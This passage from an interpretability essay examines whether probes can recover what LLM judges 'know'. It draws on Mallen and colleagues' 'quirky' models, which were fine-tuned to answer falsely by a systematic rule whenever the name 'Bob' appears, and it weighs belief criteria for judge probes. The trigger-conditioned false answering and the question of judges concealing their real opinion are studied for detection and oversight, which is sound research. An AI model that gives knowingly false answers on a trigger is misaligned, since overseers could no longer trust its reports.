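These experiments are hard to interpret because nobody knows independently what the model knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for which this is clearer. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". The wrong answers followed a rule. In addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. Fine-tuning each base model separately on 12 datasets produced 96 models.

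The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. A probe that read the model's coming answer would report Bob's mistakes, while a probe that read the truth would not. They measured how much of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful answers each probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

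The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, probes trained on Alice's easiest questions were tested on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. These results are much stronger evidence for latent knowledge than a probe that outperforms a model's answers on an ordinary benchmark, because the same model gives the right answer when the name changes.

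Probes trained without labels did worse. In the harder test, CCS and the principal component both recovered 54% of the gap. When they were trained on all the questions, including Bob's, CCS recovered only 15% and the principal component 36%, even though their supposed advantage is that they can learn from questions nobody can label. On Mistral 7B, the principal-component probe recovered 59% of the gap with a single prompt template but 6% with a mixture of templates. Ending every prompt in the mixture with the same question about factual correctness raised this to 64%.

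Probes trained with labels sometimes failed by following the model's output, especially in the later layers, but CCS and the principal component rarely did. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend that supervised probes read the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best one. Maiya and colleagues' main probes read the last layer, where this kind of failure is more likely.

The test is limited as evidence about judges because each model still had to produce the truth for Alice, so training favoured keeping a representation of the truth. Nothing similar favours keeping a separate assessment of quality in a judge that has learned to prefer long answers on every prompt. The fine-tuning method also mattered. In a comparison that left out the largest model, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap when the researchers trained a small set of added weights, but 69% when they updated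 all the weights.

Even in these models, probes could decode both the truth and a falsehood from the same activations. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not simply follow the model's output when the name changed to Alice, which suggests that the activations also carried information about Bob's false answers. That isn't surprising, since his rules relied on simple properties such as whether a sentence contained a negation. So decodability alone can't show which answer is the model's own view.

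These models could also state the truth under Alice's name, so they were able to report the information missing from Bob's answers. Some judges may likewise be able to express a preference that a probe finds but their verdicts don't show. Researchers should ask for the verdict in other ways, such as with a different role, scale or format, before concluding that a judge cannot express that preference.

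### Four criteria for belief

Farquhar and colleagues report that the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also found CCS probes that were unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot identify truth. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Judge probes meet some of these criteria better than others.

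Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where the model should be reliable. Judge probes' outputs often match human ratings, but ratings of qualities such as coherence or surprise are opinions. JudgeBench has questions with checkable answers, but the evidence from it is contradictory. Maiya and colleagues' common-sense datasets provide the best support because they mostly have clear right answers.

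Coherence requires the representation to respect logic. A judge's preference should therefore not depend on the order of the answers, and its choices among several answers should form a consistent ranking. A probe that gives each answer its own score passes the second test automatically, because numbers always have a consistent order, so its passing is not evidence about the model. A probe on pairwise prompts could fail, which makes it a better test. Even then, the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues give reason to think that passing a consistency test is weak evidence of belief.

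Uniformity requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects. Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes meet this requirement well, since most of their directions were similar across datasets. Supervised probes do worse, and the one Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar failed to transfer to RewardBench 2. Even a uniform direction may track only whether a stated choice matches the model's own.

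Judge probes have the most difficulty meeting the use criterion, which requires the model to rely on the representation when it acts. Removing the directions that Maiya and colleagues found barely affected the judges' verdicts. If the probes detect how a model assesses a choice already in the prompt, as the researchers suggest, they may have found a belief of some kind, but not the one that produces the verdict.

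The probe's training method could also affect this result. Maiya and colleagues trained their supervised probes with logistic regression, but Mallen and colleagues found that the direction this method finds had far less influence on a model's output than the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Repeating the removal experiment with a difference of averages would be a fairer test of whether the model uses the decoded judgement.

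### Is useful information enough?

Some researchers see no need to settle whether a model believes anything. What matters to Farquhar and colleagues is that something in a model's weights lets it make consistently successful predictions, and that people would like access to it. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that their conclusions hold whether or not the judge used the signal they decode, because acting on that signal improves results. For example, it helped them choose which verdicts to send to a person.

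Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a judge and a probe are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, and on those they are right 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% of the time. Regardless of what the probe detects, a developer could accept the verdicts where the two agree and check the rest.

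This view works well when people can test the probe on labelled pairs like the ones it will judge. It works less well for the problem that Christiano and colleagues described, in which nobody can label the cases that matter. A developer who wants a probe to find errors that raters miss cannot measure its accuracy on those errors, and so needs another reason to trust it. Uniformity and use could provide that reason, because a representation that the judge itself depends on across many subjects is less likely to be a shortcut that happens to fit the training labels.

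The stronger criteria also matter when someone makes a claim about the judge itself. A developer can use a probe to correct a verdict without showing that the judge knew better, but anyone who claims that the judge concealed its real opinion needs evidence that it had formed that opinion.
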